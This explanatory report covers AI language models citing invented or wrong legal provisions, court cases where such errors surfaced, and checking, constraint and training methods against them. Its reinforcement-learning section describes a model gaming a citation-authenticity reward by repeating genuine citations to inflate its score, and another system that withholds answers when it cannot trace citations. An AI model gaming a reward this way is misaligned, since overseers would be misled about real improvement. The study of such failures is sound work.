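Real but wrong provisions can look plausible. Alrajeh argues that a non-expert will find it far harder to spot a wrong number from the right law than a number from a foreign law. The many near misses in her test support this, since the article next to the right one often deals with a related subject. The number of citations in an answer gives little help either. In Liao's civil-law test, Gemma's responses that cited the gold provision averaged 2.34 citations, and those that cited only other provisions averaged 2.27. Readers also have less reason to suspect a citation when the answer itself is correct.

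*LegalCiteBench* seems to show the opposite, but the real but wrong cases it used were random substitutes, and a language model's own mistakes are usually much closer to the right answer. When Chen and colleagues asked models to check citations, the models scored 67 to 96 out of 100 at detecting the wrong cases and 41 to 76 at detecting altered volume or page numbers. A model that objected to every citation without correcting any would score 40 on either task. In one printed example, the question names the correct case and concerns time limits in Utah probate law, while the substitute is a Kansas decision about a hospital authority.

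As models stop inventing provisions, a larger share of their remaining errors will be detectable only by reading the source. Alrajeh proposes that software look up every cited article in the official text before the user sees the answer, and expects this to turn nearly all false citations into warnings. Her scoring program could catch false citations because it had a list of the right answers. In ordinary use there is no such list, and a check that the cited article exists would have passed all 12 wrong citations of Article 13.

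## What has happened when invented law reached courts and public bodies?

In the tests on Colombian and Taiwanese law, models cited real but wrong provisions much more often than invented ones. By contrast, most of the AI errors that courts have written about involve invented law, usually case law.

The fullest record is the AI Hallucination Cases database, which Damien Charlotin, a French researcher who teaches legal data analysis, started in April 2025. He includes a decision if a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on material made up by generative AI. An accusation by the other side is usually not enough.

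The database grew from about 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 1,545 on 4 June 2026 (*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). By 23 November it held 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

The number of new cases may be falling. Charlotin's database lists 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth by late November. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, but it may be smaller than it looks. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the database's total leaves 944 from earlier years, yet the database had only about 712 at the end of December 2025. Charlotin seems to have found more than 200 of the older cases later, and the counts for the latest quarters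 will probably grow in the same way.

He told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but the database can't confirm it because it contains only errors that somebody caught. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, points out that nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged.

### Why the record contains so few statutes

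Charlotin labels each error as fabricated, falsely quoted or misrepresented, and notes whether it concerns case law, a legal norm such as a statute, or something else. The table covers the 50 newest decisions in the database on 30 May 2026, which courts and tribunals had issued over the previous eleven days. A decision can be counted in several places in the table.

| Label | Decisions with this error about case law | Decisions with this error about legal norms |
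|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 37 | 4 |
| False quotes | 14 | 0 |
| Misrepresented | 26 | 3 |

Only six of the 50 decisions involve an error about a legal norm. With so few cases, the order of "fabricated" and "misrepresented" in the last column could easily be due to chance.

The database's labels also don't quite match the distinction between fabricated and misretrieved provisions. Invented wording for a real statute would fall under false quotes. A "misrepresented" norm may still be the right one for the case, since a lawyer can cite the correct section and describe it badly.

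The database contains few statutes partly because it is mostly American. According to Vaquill AI, the United States accounted for 1,492 of the 2,184 cases in October 2026, and American lawyers argue largely from earlier decisions. A lawyer might cite one statute and a dozen cases on what it means, so there are more chances to cite a false case. Models also seem to be worse at recalling cases than statutes, as the Japanese bar exam test suggested.

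How courts come to suspect AI probably matters even more. Courts often don't know which tool a lawyer used. Of the 587 American entries involving a lawyer, 321 list the tool only as "implied" and 145 as "unidentified". In many of these, the judge presumably inferred AI use from the false citation itself. That inference is easy when the cited case does not exist, since lawyers seldom invented whole cases before 2023. But a lawyer who cites section 12 instead of section 13 just looks careless, like the prosecutors who miscited statutes long before language models existed.

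So a misretrieved provision will usually be missing from the database even if an AI system supplied it. The database is good evidence that invented law reaches courts, but it can't show whether invented or misretrieved provisions reach them more often.

### Statutes that do not exist

Some parties have cited whole statutes that no legislature passed. In November 2025 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which decides small civil disputes, dealt with a reference to the "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act". The tribunal found that no such act existed and declined to consider it. Charlotin records that the reference came from a lawyer.

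British Columbia does have a Fraudulent Conveyance Act. The invented title reads like a half-remembered version of the real one, and a busy reader could miss the difference. Anyone who searched the province's statutes for the exact title would see at once that it wasn't there.

Four of the 50 decisions in the table concern fabricated norms. In *Cork v Smith*, which the Chancery court in England decided on 22 May 2026, a lawyer relied on three fabricated norms and misrepresented a fourth norm. The other three decisions, from Florida, Indiana and British Columbia, each involve one fabricated norm cited by a person without a lawyer.

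The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from 2026 and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. Some involved nonexistent statutes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). Others did not concern invented law, including one in which a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would make a judge weep.

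American federal rules require lawyers to base their legal arguments on existing law or on a serious case for changing it. In the 2023 New York case about court decisions that ChatGPT made up, the judge applied this requirement and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). The same reasoning would apply to a fake statute.

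In a Spanish case from 2024, a lawyer in the northern region of Navarre filed a criminal complaint that relied on Colombia's penal code. The case lies between the two errors because the provisions were real but had never been in force in Spain. The lawyer blamed careless use of ChatGPT. The region's High Court of Justice investigated whether the lawyer had acted in bad faith and closed the matter that September without a fine.

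This mistake is easier to make in Spanish than in a language like Danish, because some twenty countries have penal codes in Spanish and a model learns from all of them. A careless check can also miss it. The Colombian code has 476 articles and the Spanish one has more than 600, so almost any Colombian article number also exists in the Spanish code, where the article is usually about something else. To discover the error, a clerk would have to compare the wording as well as the number.

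### A court order that misquoted a Mississippi law

An invented provision does more damage once a judge has adopted it. The best-documented example concerns Mississippi's House Bill 1193, a 2025 law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and colleges. Teachers, students and parents sued, and on 20 July 2025 a federal judge, Henry Wingate, issued a temporary restraining order, a short emergency measure that blocked parts of the law.

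His order attributed four quoted phrases to the law: "critical race theory", "institutional bias", "race or sex scapegoating" and "race or sex stereotyping". Arrington reports in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (2026) that none of them appears in the bill. Looking up the bill's number would not have exposed this fabricated provision. The order also named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record.

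The false phrases may have come from a related text. House Bill 1193 forbids schools to engage in certain "divisive concepts", such as the idea that people are inherently racist or sexist because of their race or sex. An executive order President Trump signed in September 2020 contained a very similar list and defined "race or sex stereotyping" and "race or sex scapegoating". Several states later borrowed from that list. A model trained on many of these texts could plausibly attribute the wording of one to another.

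Corder (2025) reports in *Motion filed to correct errant federal order blocking Mississippi's anti-DEI law* that both sides noticed the errors. Two days after the order, the state's Attorney General consulted the plaintiffs and filed a motion asking the court to correct it, pointing out, among other things, that it quoted terms that are not in the law. The next day Wingate replaced the order with a corrected one and removed the original from public view.

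That October, Wingate (2025) explained in a letter that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. An early draft had gone onto the court's public file by mistake, without the usual review. He had earlier called the errors "clerical", and he wrote that he had meant a failure to confirm information rather than a fault in the core legal reasoning. In the letter that prompted this reply, Senator Charles Grassley (2025) had listed "misquoting the statutory text" among the order's serious inaccuracies and argued that such errors were substantive, not clerical.

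Grassley has the better argument about the misquotation. To decide whether a law restricts free speech, a judge must compare its words with the Constitution, and a law that bans "critical race theory" by name is different from the one Mississippi passed. Still, the false phrases probably did not decide the case. In August 2025 Wingate replaced the restraining order with a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the end of the lawsuit. *Jackson Federation of Teachers, et al. vs. Lynn Fitch, et al* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi, 2025), the ruling that granted the injunction, sets out the law's real wording at length and still blocks the parts that the plaintiffs had challenged.

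On 22 October 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and gave the case to another judge. It cited "extraordinarily grave errors", as Robinson reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (2026). Mississippi can now enforce the law while the case continues. The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

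The ruling does not clearly establish that a court order must be vacated if it misquotes a statute. The false phrases were in the July restraining order, but the court vacated the August injunction. The court also objected to the invented parties and facts, and to what it saw as misreadings of Supreme Court decisions. Two of the three judges joined that reasoning. The third agreed with the outcome but joined only the opinion's last paragraph.

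Wingate's replacement order still cited a nonexistent case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, as a decision of another federal appeals court. The news site Mississippi Today had questioned the citation in July 2025. It is not among the errors that Corder reports from the state's motion, so the court may have fixed only what the parties had pointed out.

Wingate has since told his staff to print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft, a step that would have exposed *Cousins*. A second clerk must now review each draft. Wingate's letter does not describe a similar routine for the statutes that an order quotes.

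### An arbitrator's six authorities

In Quebec, false authorities led a court to annul a decision whose legal conclusion the court itself thought was right.

A Montreal clinic, the Osman Health Centre, claimed CA$1.2 million from a public health authority. Its agreement required a written notice of disagreement within 90 days, and the authority argued that the notice was late. The clinic and its association, ARIHQ, replied that they had three years, and that Quebec's Civil Code does not allow a contract to change the time limit for bringing a claim. In August 2025 the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, accepted the 90-day deadline and dismissed the claim.

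His analysis relied on six authorities. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, five did not exist (three court cases, an academic article and an arbitral award), and the sixth, a real labour tribunal decision, did not support the point. None was a statute. Checking whether each source existed would have caught all but the tribunal decision.

The clinic and ARIHQ asked the Quebec Superior Court to annul the award. They argued that the award was wrong about the Civil Code and that the arbitrator had delegated part of his decision to AI. The court rejected the first argument. It held that an arbitrator's legal mistake is not a ground for annulment, and that the 90-day rule was valid anyway because it governed how to raise a claim and did not change the time limit for suing.

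The second argument succeeded. In April 2026 Judge Martin Sheehan annulled the award because the parties had chosen an arbitrator and were entitled to his decision. He ordered them to pick a new arbitrator within 60 days, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026). An arbitrator may get help from researchers or translators, but he may not delegate the reasoning and writing. Sheehan inferred from the award that Jeanniot had done so, since every authority in the analysis was either invented or irrelevant.

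*You Couldn't Make it Up*, a post on the law blog Administrative Law Matters, treats this as an ordinary case of improper delegation, in which the person with the power to decide let something else do it. That seems right, so the ruling has less to do with the principle of legality than one might think from the false authorities. An arbitrator who had misread six real cases by himself would have made an error of law, and the award would have stood.

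Invented authorities do not always undo a decision. Sheehan said that a court may keep an award if the fault could not reasonably have affected the result, for instance because the false citations were peripheral. In this case, they were the only legal support. Although Sheehan agreed with the arbitrator about the 90-day rule, the false citations could still have affected the result. If the arbitrator had not done the reasoning, nobody could know what he would have concluded, and a new arbitrator might see the facts differently.

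When the Mississippi case was argued, a Fifth Circuit judge raised a similar point by asking whether the appeals court could be confident that made-up citations had not swayed the lower court, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*.

This reasoning works for authorities that support a conclusion, but less well for a provision that creates the power to decide. If a judge in Anna's town had convicted her under the invented Article 4, showing that the judge would have convicted her anyway would not justify the conviction unless some real provision covered the ride.

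### From the parties to the judge

False law in a judgment can come from a lawyer as well as from the judge's own office, because judges often adopt what lawyers write, particularly when the other side does not object.

In May 2026, the California Court of Appeal in *H. C. v. Contreras* reversed a Fresno County court's decision to deny a child a protective order and sent the case back. Charlotin's entry lists one error of each kind, a fabricated case and a misrepresented legal norm. It names both a lawyer and the judge as users of AI, though the AI use is only implied.

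The reversal is weak evidence of how appeal courts treat false law, because the lower court had also never answered a timely request for a statement of decision, the document in which a California judge gives the reasons for a ruling. That failure alone can lead to a reversal if it caused harm.

Invented law is more dangerous when nobody notices it. In *Campos and Munoz*, a California dispute over visits to a dog after a couple separated, the trial court's order relied partly on invented case law. According to AALRR's *A Plaintiff, a Defendant and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap*, no one pointed this out until it was too late. The opposing party is normally the best safeguard because it has a reason to look up every citation, but if it doesn't, the invented case may end up in the judge's order.

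False citations from a judge's chambers can also involve real cases. On the day Wingate replaced his restraining order, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew an opinion that misstated the outcomes of cases and contained false quotations from them, according to ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*. A lawyer had pointed out the false quotations, which someone checking only whether the cases existed would have missed.

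No court in these incidents convicted anyone under an invented provision. The decisions concerned a restriction on schools, a payment, a protective order and a dog. Criminal courts may be more careful, since the charge has to name an offence and both sides argue over its elements. Such convictions may also have happened without anyone noticing the mistake.

### Unlawful debts without generative AI

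Public bodies can apply rules that no parliament enacted even when no language model is involved. From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to identify welfare overpayments. The law based welfare payments on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the software took a person's yearly income from tax records and averaged it across the year's fortnights. Someone who earned A$13,000 in six months of work, and claimed benefits only in the six months without work, appeared to have earned A$500 every fortnight and to owe money back. If that person could not produce old payslips, officials treated the average as their actual income. The provisions on recovering overpayments were real, but they required an actual overpayment, so the error was closer to misretrieval than to a fabricated provision. The averaging rule had no basis in statute. Government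 lawyers had warned of this in 2014, and Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled against the practice in 2017. The government did not concede the point in court until November 2019. A federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

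## Can a system be prevented from citing a provision that does not exist?

A title search would have shown that the "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act" does not exist, and a program can run the same search on every citation before a lawyer or judge sees the answer. Engineers can also restrict a model to an approved list of citations, or train it to invent citations less often.

A lookup or an approved list can keep out nonexistent article numbers entirely if the list is complete and the software detects every citation. Training has so far only made invented citations rarer. Invented wording is harder to exclude than invented numbers.

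### The existence check, step by step

The program needs the model's finished answer and a register. In outline it works like this:

```
for each citation in the answer:
    ref = the citation in standard form
    if ref is unreadable, or the register does not cover that law:
        report "cannot resolve"
    else if the register has no provision ref:
        report "not found"
    else if the answer quotes ref, and the quotation does not match the text:
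        report "not found (wording)"
    else:
        report "found"
```

Suppose an answer cites "Art. 1300 of the PRC Civil Code". The program recognizes the citation by its pattern, an abbreviation followed by a number and the name of a law, and rewrites it in standard form as "law: Civil Code of China, article: 1300". It then checks the register. Because the register holds the whole code, which ends at Article 1260, the program can report "not found". If the register held only some of the articles, the program should report "cannot resolve" instead.

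Suppose the answer cites Article 1062 and quotes it as saying that "debts incurred by either spouse are joint debts". The number passes because Article 1062 exists. The program then searches the article's text for the quoted words. The article is about the property that spouses own jointly and doesn't contain the quoted sentence, so the program reports that it could not find the wording.

This last step checks only text in quotation marks. If the model had written, without quoting, that Article 1062 makes both spouses liable for each other's debts, the program would have had no quotation to compare and would have reported "found".

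Even a perfect existence check would catch few errors in a model whose wrong citations are mostly to real law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, deleting every nonexistent norm would have raised the share of correct citations from 53.2% to about 54%.

### Turning a citation into an address

Article 1300 is an easy case because the code numbers its articles in a single sequence, but German lawyers often pack several references into one string. For example, "§ 2 Abs. 1 Nr. 1, Nr. 7, Abs. 2 UrhG" refers to three places in section 2 of the Copyright Act: item 1 of paragraph 1, item 7 of paragraph 1, and paragraph 2. A program that searches the register for the whole string will find nothing, even if all three provisions exist.

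Official identifiers make the lookup simpler. Under the European Legislation Identifier, a voluntary scheme that EU member states have been adopting since 2012, publishers give each act a permanent web address built from standard parts. The GDPR's address contains "reg/2016/679", for regulation 679 of 2016. Publishers can add parts for a single article or for the version of a particular date. With such an identifier, the program does not have to work out which act "the Data Protection Regulation" refers to. It must still look the identifier up, because a model can also generate one for an act that does not exist, such as "reg/2016/9999".

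Most lawyers and models don't write identifiers, so someone has to build a resolver, a program that turns ordinary citations into exact locations in a register. *Bundesrecht* (Darji, Heckelmann and colleagues, 2026) presents one for German federal law. The resolver splits a citation into its parts, expands it into separate references in standard form, and fetches the text of each from a copy of 6,873 laws and regulations taken from the German government's official website.

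Converting references to a standard form makes them much easier to match. In a test on different spellings of the same references, collected from court decisions, comparing the strings directly found 0.2% of the matching pairs, while comparing the standard forms found 99%.

The last step was tested on 200 citation strings from court decisions, which expanded into 433 references. The resolver returned the correct text for 409 of them (94.5%), judged against the official website. All 98 references to whole sections and all 104 to paragraphs were correct. References to single sentences were the least accurate, with 75 of 90 correct, mostly because the resolver miscounted sentences around lists.

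The researchers excluded references to provisions since repealed or renumbered and did not plant any false ones, so the 94.5% does not measure how often the resolver detects invented provisions. The resolver also has only the current text of each law, so a section that was in force in 2015 but has since gone would look like an invented one.

Using the resolver as an existence check has another problem. If a citation names a sentence that doesn't exist, the resolver returns the paragraph that should contain it and notes the substitution. This helps a reader who wants to see the law, but software that ignores the note would accept a citation to the ninth sentence of a three-sentence paragraph. Treating every such fallback as an invention would also be wrong, because seven of the 24 errors were real references for which the resolver had fallen back to a broader provision. "Cannot resolve" seems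 the right report for these cases.

### When does a quotation match?

The simplest test of a quotation is whether it appears in the provision character for character. This turns out to be too strict. Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, used language models to write 1,915 questions and answers about Canadian federal legislation, and wanted to keep only answers with genuine quotations. They found that the answering model often joined the opening words of a provision to the one subparagraph that mattered and skipped the rest. Lawyers quote like this all the time, but a character-by-character test would call it fabrication. So they sorted quotations into six tiers:

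| Tier | What the program finds in the statute | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The identical string | Yes |
| Normalised | The same string once spacing and text formatting are ignored | Yes |
| Cleaned | The same string once quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation are ignored too | Yes |
| Assembled | Separate fragments, each of them word for word | Yes |
| Partial | At least half of the fragments | No |
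| Unsupported | Less than that | No |

The fourth tier has a weakness. Suppose Article 1 of Anna's town reads, "Anyone who takes another person's movable thing intending to keep it commits an offence." A model could quote it as "Anyone who takes another person's movable thing … commits an offence." Both fragments are genuine, so the quotation counts as assembled, but it omits "intending to keep it", the words that would acquit Anna. A program could show the reader the omitted words, but somebody would still have to judge whether they matter.

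Xu and colleagues then trained a small model on their data and checked its quotations on 195 new questions. When the model was given the statute, 19.5% of its quotations were unsupported, compared with 83.2% without it. Before training, the figure without the statute was 96.7%. Supplying the statute therefore removes most invented wording, at least for a model of this size, but the remaining unsupported quotations still need to be caught.

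Other software is also worse at checking a citation's wording than at confirming that the source exists. The best checking agent in *Who Checks the Citations?* reliably spotted nonexistent US cases but did poorly on misquotations and wrong page references.

### One judgment as the register

A register doesn't have to contain a country's whole law. If the question is which sources a judge cited, for example, the judgment itself lists them all.

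Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, used this idea on Italian tax cases. They had a language model break 328,605 judgments into separate legal issues and list the law cited on each. Where it could, a parser then converted the citations in both the judgment and the list into official identifiers, which have separate schemes for Italian legislation, court decisions and EU documents. The software deleted any listed citation it could not find in the judgment. To avoid deleting too much, it also accepted a match of the exact text, or of the document's number with the year close by.

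Two tax-law experts checked the 264 citations the model listed for 50 judgments and found 31 false ones. The filter removed 29 of these, which cut the false-citation rate from 11.7% to 0.9%, but it also removed 7 of the 233 valid citations.

The two false citations that remained were court decisions attributed to the wrong court. The looser test accepted them because their number and year happened to match something in the judgment. Of the 31 false citations, 20 were supposed "principles" of law, which have no official identifier, so the researchers had to write their own closed list of 182 entries. Excluding principles, only 4.7% of citations were false to begin with.

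This filter checks whether the judge mentioned a provision, not whether the provision exists in a statute book. It would delete a real provision the judge had not mentioned and keep an invented one the judge had copied from a lawyer's brief.

### False alarms from incomplete registers

Ovcharov shows that an incomplete register can make real provisions look invented. He checked AI answers about Ukrainian law against a network of provisions built from citations in court decisions. With a sparse version of the network, between 13% and 21% of the citations seemed to be hallucinated. He then searched the official legislation registry for all 54 different citations that the sparse network had flagged for a retrieval-based system, and found that all of them were real. They were missing from the network because the courts in his data had not cited them.

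A denser network flagged only four citations. Two were confirmed inventions, one was a real article missing from the network, and the fourth remained unresolved. An earlier version of the paper treated the 54 false alarms as a sign of useful caution. The current version treats them as a fault in the register, which seems right, since a lawyer who gets 54 false warnings in a row will probably ignore the next one.

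How much this matters depends on how often the model invents law. Let $f$ be the share of a model's citations that are invented and $g$ the share of its real citations that the register lacks. If the check flags everything missing from the register, then

$$\text{share of warnings that are false} = \frac{g(1-f)}{f + g(1-f)}$$

If a system warns about every citation missing from its register, and the register lacks 1% of the real provisions a model cites, some warnings will be false. In *NitiBench+*, OpenThai 2.0 Legal invented 19.4% of its citations, so about 4% of its warnings would be false. For a model that invented only 0.2%, about 83% would be false. As models invent fewer citations, the register therefore has to be more complete for warnings to be reliable.

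When a register has known gaps, the obvious remedy is to report "cannot resolve" for a citation it lacks. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) does this for US law, looking up legal citations in CourtListener, a free database of court decisions, and recording missing ones as unverifiable instead of fabricated. It also notes that a missing source can make a real citation look false but never the reverse. That holds only if nothing false gets into the register, and for a few days Westlaw and Lexis both contained a case that ChatGPT had made up.

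*Falkor-IRAC* (Bose, 2026) is less consistent about what a missing case means. Its system for Indian law accepts an answer only if it can trace the cited cases and statutes through a network of stored judgments. Otherwise it returns the answer to the model for revision, and after two failed revisions it gives no answer. Bose says that a case missing from his collection may well exist, but the system's message for such a case is "Possible hallucination."

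In his test, the system recognised eight real cases and rejected two invented ones. The collection held 51 judgments, so the system would also have rejected nearly every other judgment the Indian Supreme Court has given.

### Restricting what the model can write

Constrained decoding prevents the invention from being written in the first place. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token it knows. The software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the rest:

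$$p'(y) = \frac{p(y)}{\text{total probability of the permitted tokens}} \quad \text{if } y \text{ is permitted, otherwise } 0$$

The software can determine which tokens are permitted by storing the approved citations in a trie. This is a tree in which every path from the root spells out one permitted string, and strings that begin the same way share the start of the path. For Anna's town, the path runs through "Article" and then splits into branches for 1, 2 and 3, but not 4.

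Suppose that after "Article" the model gives a probability of 60% to "4", 25% to "1", 10% to "3" and 5% to "2". Without the constraint, it will most likely cite Article 4, which does not exist. The constraint sets the probability of "4" to zero and scales up the others, to 62.5% for "1", 25% for "3" and 12.5% for "2", so the model will most likely cite Article 1.

The same thing can happen less obviously with longer numbers. Suppose a model writes digit by digit and would otherwise cite Article 1300 of the Chinese Civil Code. The trie allows 1, 3 and 0, then blocks every further digit because the Code has no Articles 1300 to 1309. The citation therefore ends as Article 130, a real provision about exercising civil rights without interference. The model may never have given that article much probability.

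The number of provisions is no longer much of an obstacle. In *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, Xu and Bouyarmane (2026) compute in advance which tokens may follow each point in the trie. Their program prepared a list of 100,000 strings in 67 milliseconds and stored the results in about 8 megabytes. The German collection in *Bundesrecht* has 107,788 sections, so a trie of every section of German federal law looks feasible.

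In their accuracy tests, which did not involve law, six models had to choose the right label for questions, voice commands and messages to a bank from lists of up to 150 labels. By design, the constraint made every output a valid label. In 21 of the 24 combinations of model and task, the most accurate method used the constraint.

### Does the constraint hide errors?

The worked examples suggest an objection to constrained decoding. It replaces an invented article, which is easy to expose, with a real one that may be just as wrong and is harder to notice. On this view, the system makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it still makes are more dangerous.

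Xu and Bouyarmane's figures allow a rough answer, although their study was not designed to test this question. An invalid label corresponds to an invented provision, and a valid but wrong label corresponds to a misretrieved one. The table shows the results for the bank messages when the models answered directly, as percentages of answers. The shares of valid but wrong labels were calculated from the published accuracy and validity.

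| Model | Free: right | Free: valid but wrong | Free: invalid | Constrained: right | Constrained: valid but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.8 | 1.8 | 93.4 | 24.8 | 75.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.4 | 30.0 | 21.6 | 53.4 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.8 | 29.4 | 21.8 | 56.8 | 43.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78.2 | 12.0 | 9.8 | 81.3 | 18.7 |
| Gemma3 12B | 71.6 | 28.2 | 0.2 | 71.6 | 28.4 |

The objection holds for the weak models. The smallest one produced an obviously invalid label in 93.4% of its unconstrained answers, which would have alerted users. Under the constraint, a quarter of its answers were right and three quarters were plausible mistakes. The constraint hardly changed Gemma3 12B's answers, because that model almost never wrote an invalid label without it. Similarly, if a model invents only 0.2% of its citations, a constraint can turn few visible inventions into hidden errors.

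Constraining a model can also make it less accurate. On the task with 150 labels, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 72.4% to 63.0% when it answered directly, but rose to 73.8% when it was allowed to reason first.

The most worrying result for law comes from a much longer list, the 74,719 diagnosis codes that American hospitals use. Every constrained answer was a real code, but none was correct. Unconstrained answers matched to the nearest code were also all wrong, so the constraint did not cause the errors. Xu and Bouyarmane attribute them to the limits of the model. But a national statute book is about as long as this list, and a reader who saw only the output would have no sign that the model had failed.

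Programmers face a similar problem when models call functions that a software library doesn't have. According to *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026), constrained decoding reduced these invented calls on one set of programming tasks, but results on two other sets varied by model.

Checking citations after the answer is written may lead to the same problem. If a system makes the model rewrite its answer until all citations pass, as Bose's does for up to two attempts, the final answer may cite a real provision that has nothing to do with the case. With a later check, however, the software can record the failed attempts and show them to the reader.

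Constrained decoding software could keep a similar record by reporting how much probability it discards, which was 60% in Anna's example. A large loss would suggest that the model was heading towards a citation to a provision that doesn't exist. This would need testing, because a model can also assign high probability to a real article that is the wrong one. Adding "no provision applies" to the permitted strings would at least let the model output something other than a citation.

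The constraint also covers only what the list contains, so a model limited to real article numbers can still misdescribe the article in the next sentence. The safest arrangement is probably to let the model choose the number and have ordinary software insert the official text.

### Training against invention

Training changes the model itself, so in principle it helps even when the model cannot consult a register as it answers. Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tried this on Chinese law in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*. They first built LegalHalBench, a test of 1,988 questions that covers five kinds of error: a wrong law name, a wrong article number, an invented provision, a real but irrelevant provision, and advice that contradicts the law. One score gives the share of cited statutes whose name, number and content are all correct. Another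 rates the statutes' relevance to the question from 0 to 10.

The training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate about 16,000 answers with correct citations. In the second, it answered the training questions itself, and the method pushed it towards the good answer and away from its own. After each round, the researchers dropped the questions that the model now answered well and without false statutes, so that later rounds concentrated on the hard ones. The quantity that this second stage tries to make small is, in outline,

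$$\text{loss} = h \cdot \text{loss}_{\text{good}} + \text{loss}_{\text{pair}}$$

Here $\text{loss}_{\text{good}}$ is high when the model assigns the good answer a low probability, and $\text{loss}_{\text{pair}}$ is high when the model does not favour the good answer over its own. The weight $h$ depends on the false statutes in the model's own answer. The loss includes $\text{loss}_{\text{good}}$ because legal users want provisions word for word, and learning which of two answers is better may not teach a model to recite them.

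With GLM4-9B, the share of fully correct statutes rose from 6.5% to 26.9% after the first stage and to 38.4% after three rounds of the second. Relevance also rose, from 5.1 to 7.0, so the training did not simply replace invented statutes with irrelevant ones. The other model, Qwen2-7B, came closer to doing so after the first stage, when its share of correct statutes rose from 7.5% to 24.2% but relevance fell from 5.6 to 5.2. The second stage raised relevance to 5.9.

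More than 60% of the better model's statutes still had at least one faulty element. That is a strict measure, and both models date from 2024, but nobody could rely on such a system without looking up its citations. The quality of the underlying model also seems to matter more than legal training. In *NitiBench+*, a version of GLM 5.3 Flash with extra legal training invented 11.1% of its sections, compared with 14.9% without that training, while the best general models invented close to none.

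### A reward for genuine citations

Reinforcement learning is a more direct approach. The model writes answers, a program scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, used several scores, one of which measures whether the cited statutes are authentic:

$$R = \frac{\text{number of genuine statute citations}}{\text{number of all statute citations}}, \qquad R = 0 \text{ if the answer cites none}$$

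The program checks whether a citation is genuine by first finding the real statute whose text is most similar to the citation's content. It then requires the same number, an accepted name for the law, and content that appears word for word in the official text. This last requirement is strict enough to reject a lawyer's selective quotation.

The researchers suspected that a model might learn to exploit the reward. To test this, they kept the reward switched on throughout the training of a model based on Qwen3-8B. The average reward rose from 0.542 to 0.934, but the score for applying the right statutes barely changed, from 0.667 to 0.669, while the number of citations per answer rose from 3.18 to 12.46.

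The model had learned to repeat genuine citations. An answer with two genuine citations and one false one scores 67%. If the model adds nine more mentions of the genuine ones, 11 of its 12 citations are genuine and it scores 92%, even though the false one remains. On average, the trained model mentioned each correct and relevant statute 4.87 times, up from 1.21 before training.

Repetition may not explain the whole gain. Multiplying the averages gives a drop from roughly 1.5 false citations per answer to 0.8, a crude estimate because averages of ratios don't multiply exactly. But an engineer who watched only the reward would still have badly overestimated the improvement.

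To fix this, the researchers switch off the reward once it stops improving the model's results on separate test cases, and return to the best version so far. With this schedule, the reward reached only 0.761, but the model cited 4.27 statutes per answer and applied them slightly better (0.681). Counting each provision once would be a simpler fix for the repetition, but it would not stop a model from padding its answer with different provisions that are real but irrelevant.

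Giving zero reward to answers without citations creates another problem. Some rule for these answers is needed, because a model that earned full marks for citing nothing would soon stop citing. But a reward of zero scores an answer without citations the same as one whose citations are all invented, so it encourages guessing, as do the ordinary tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised. The training also rewards deciding the case correctly, which may offset this. On its own, the authenticity reward would give nothing to a model that correctly told the prosecutor that no article covers Anna's ride, but full marks to one that quoted Article 1 word for word.

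## What must be checked once a provision is known to exist?

If the prosecutor's system quotes Article 1 word for word against Anna, the citation passes every existence check and is still wrong. Catching it takes an applicability check, which asks several questions about a provision that everyone agrees is real:

1. Was it in force on the relevant date?
2. Does it bind in this place, and at the rank that the claim needs?
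3. Do its conditions match the facts?
4. Does it support the claim that someone is making with it?

A database with good dates and labels can settle much of the first two questions. For the other two, somebody usually has to read the provision and the case file.

### An act before the amendment, a trial after it

Anna rode the bicycle on 10 May. Suppose the town then enacts a real Article 4, which punishes the unauthorised use of vehicles from 1 July, and tries her under it in September. A check against the current register would confirm that Article 4 exists, but the court must still acquit her because the principle of legality requires the law to predate the act.

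A program can apply this rule if the register stores the dates of each version of a provision. Let $s$ be the day a version took effect, $e$ the day it ceased to apply and $t$ the day of the act. The version covers the act only if

$$s \le t < e$$

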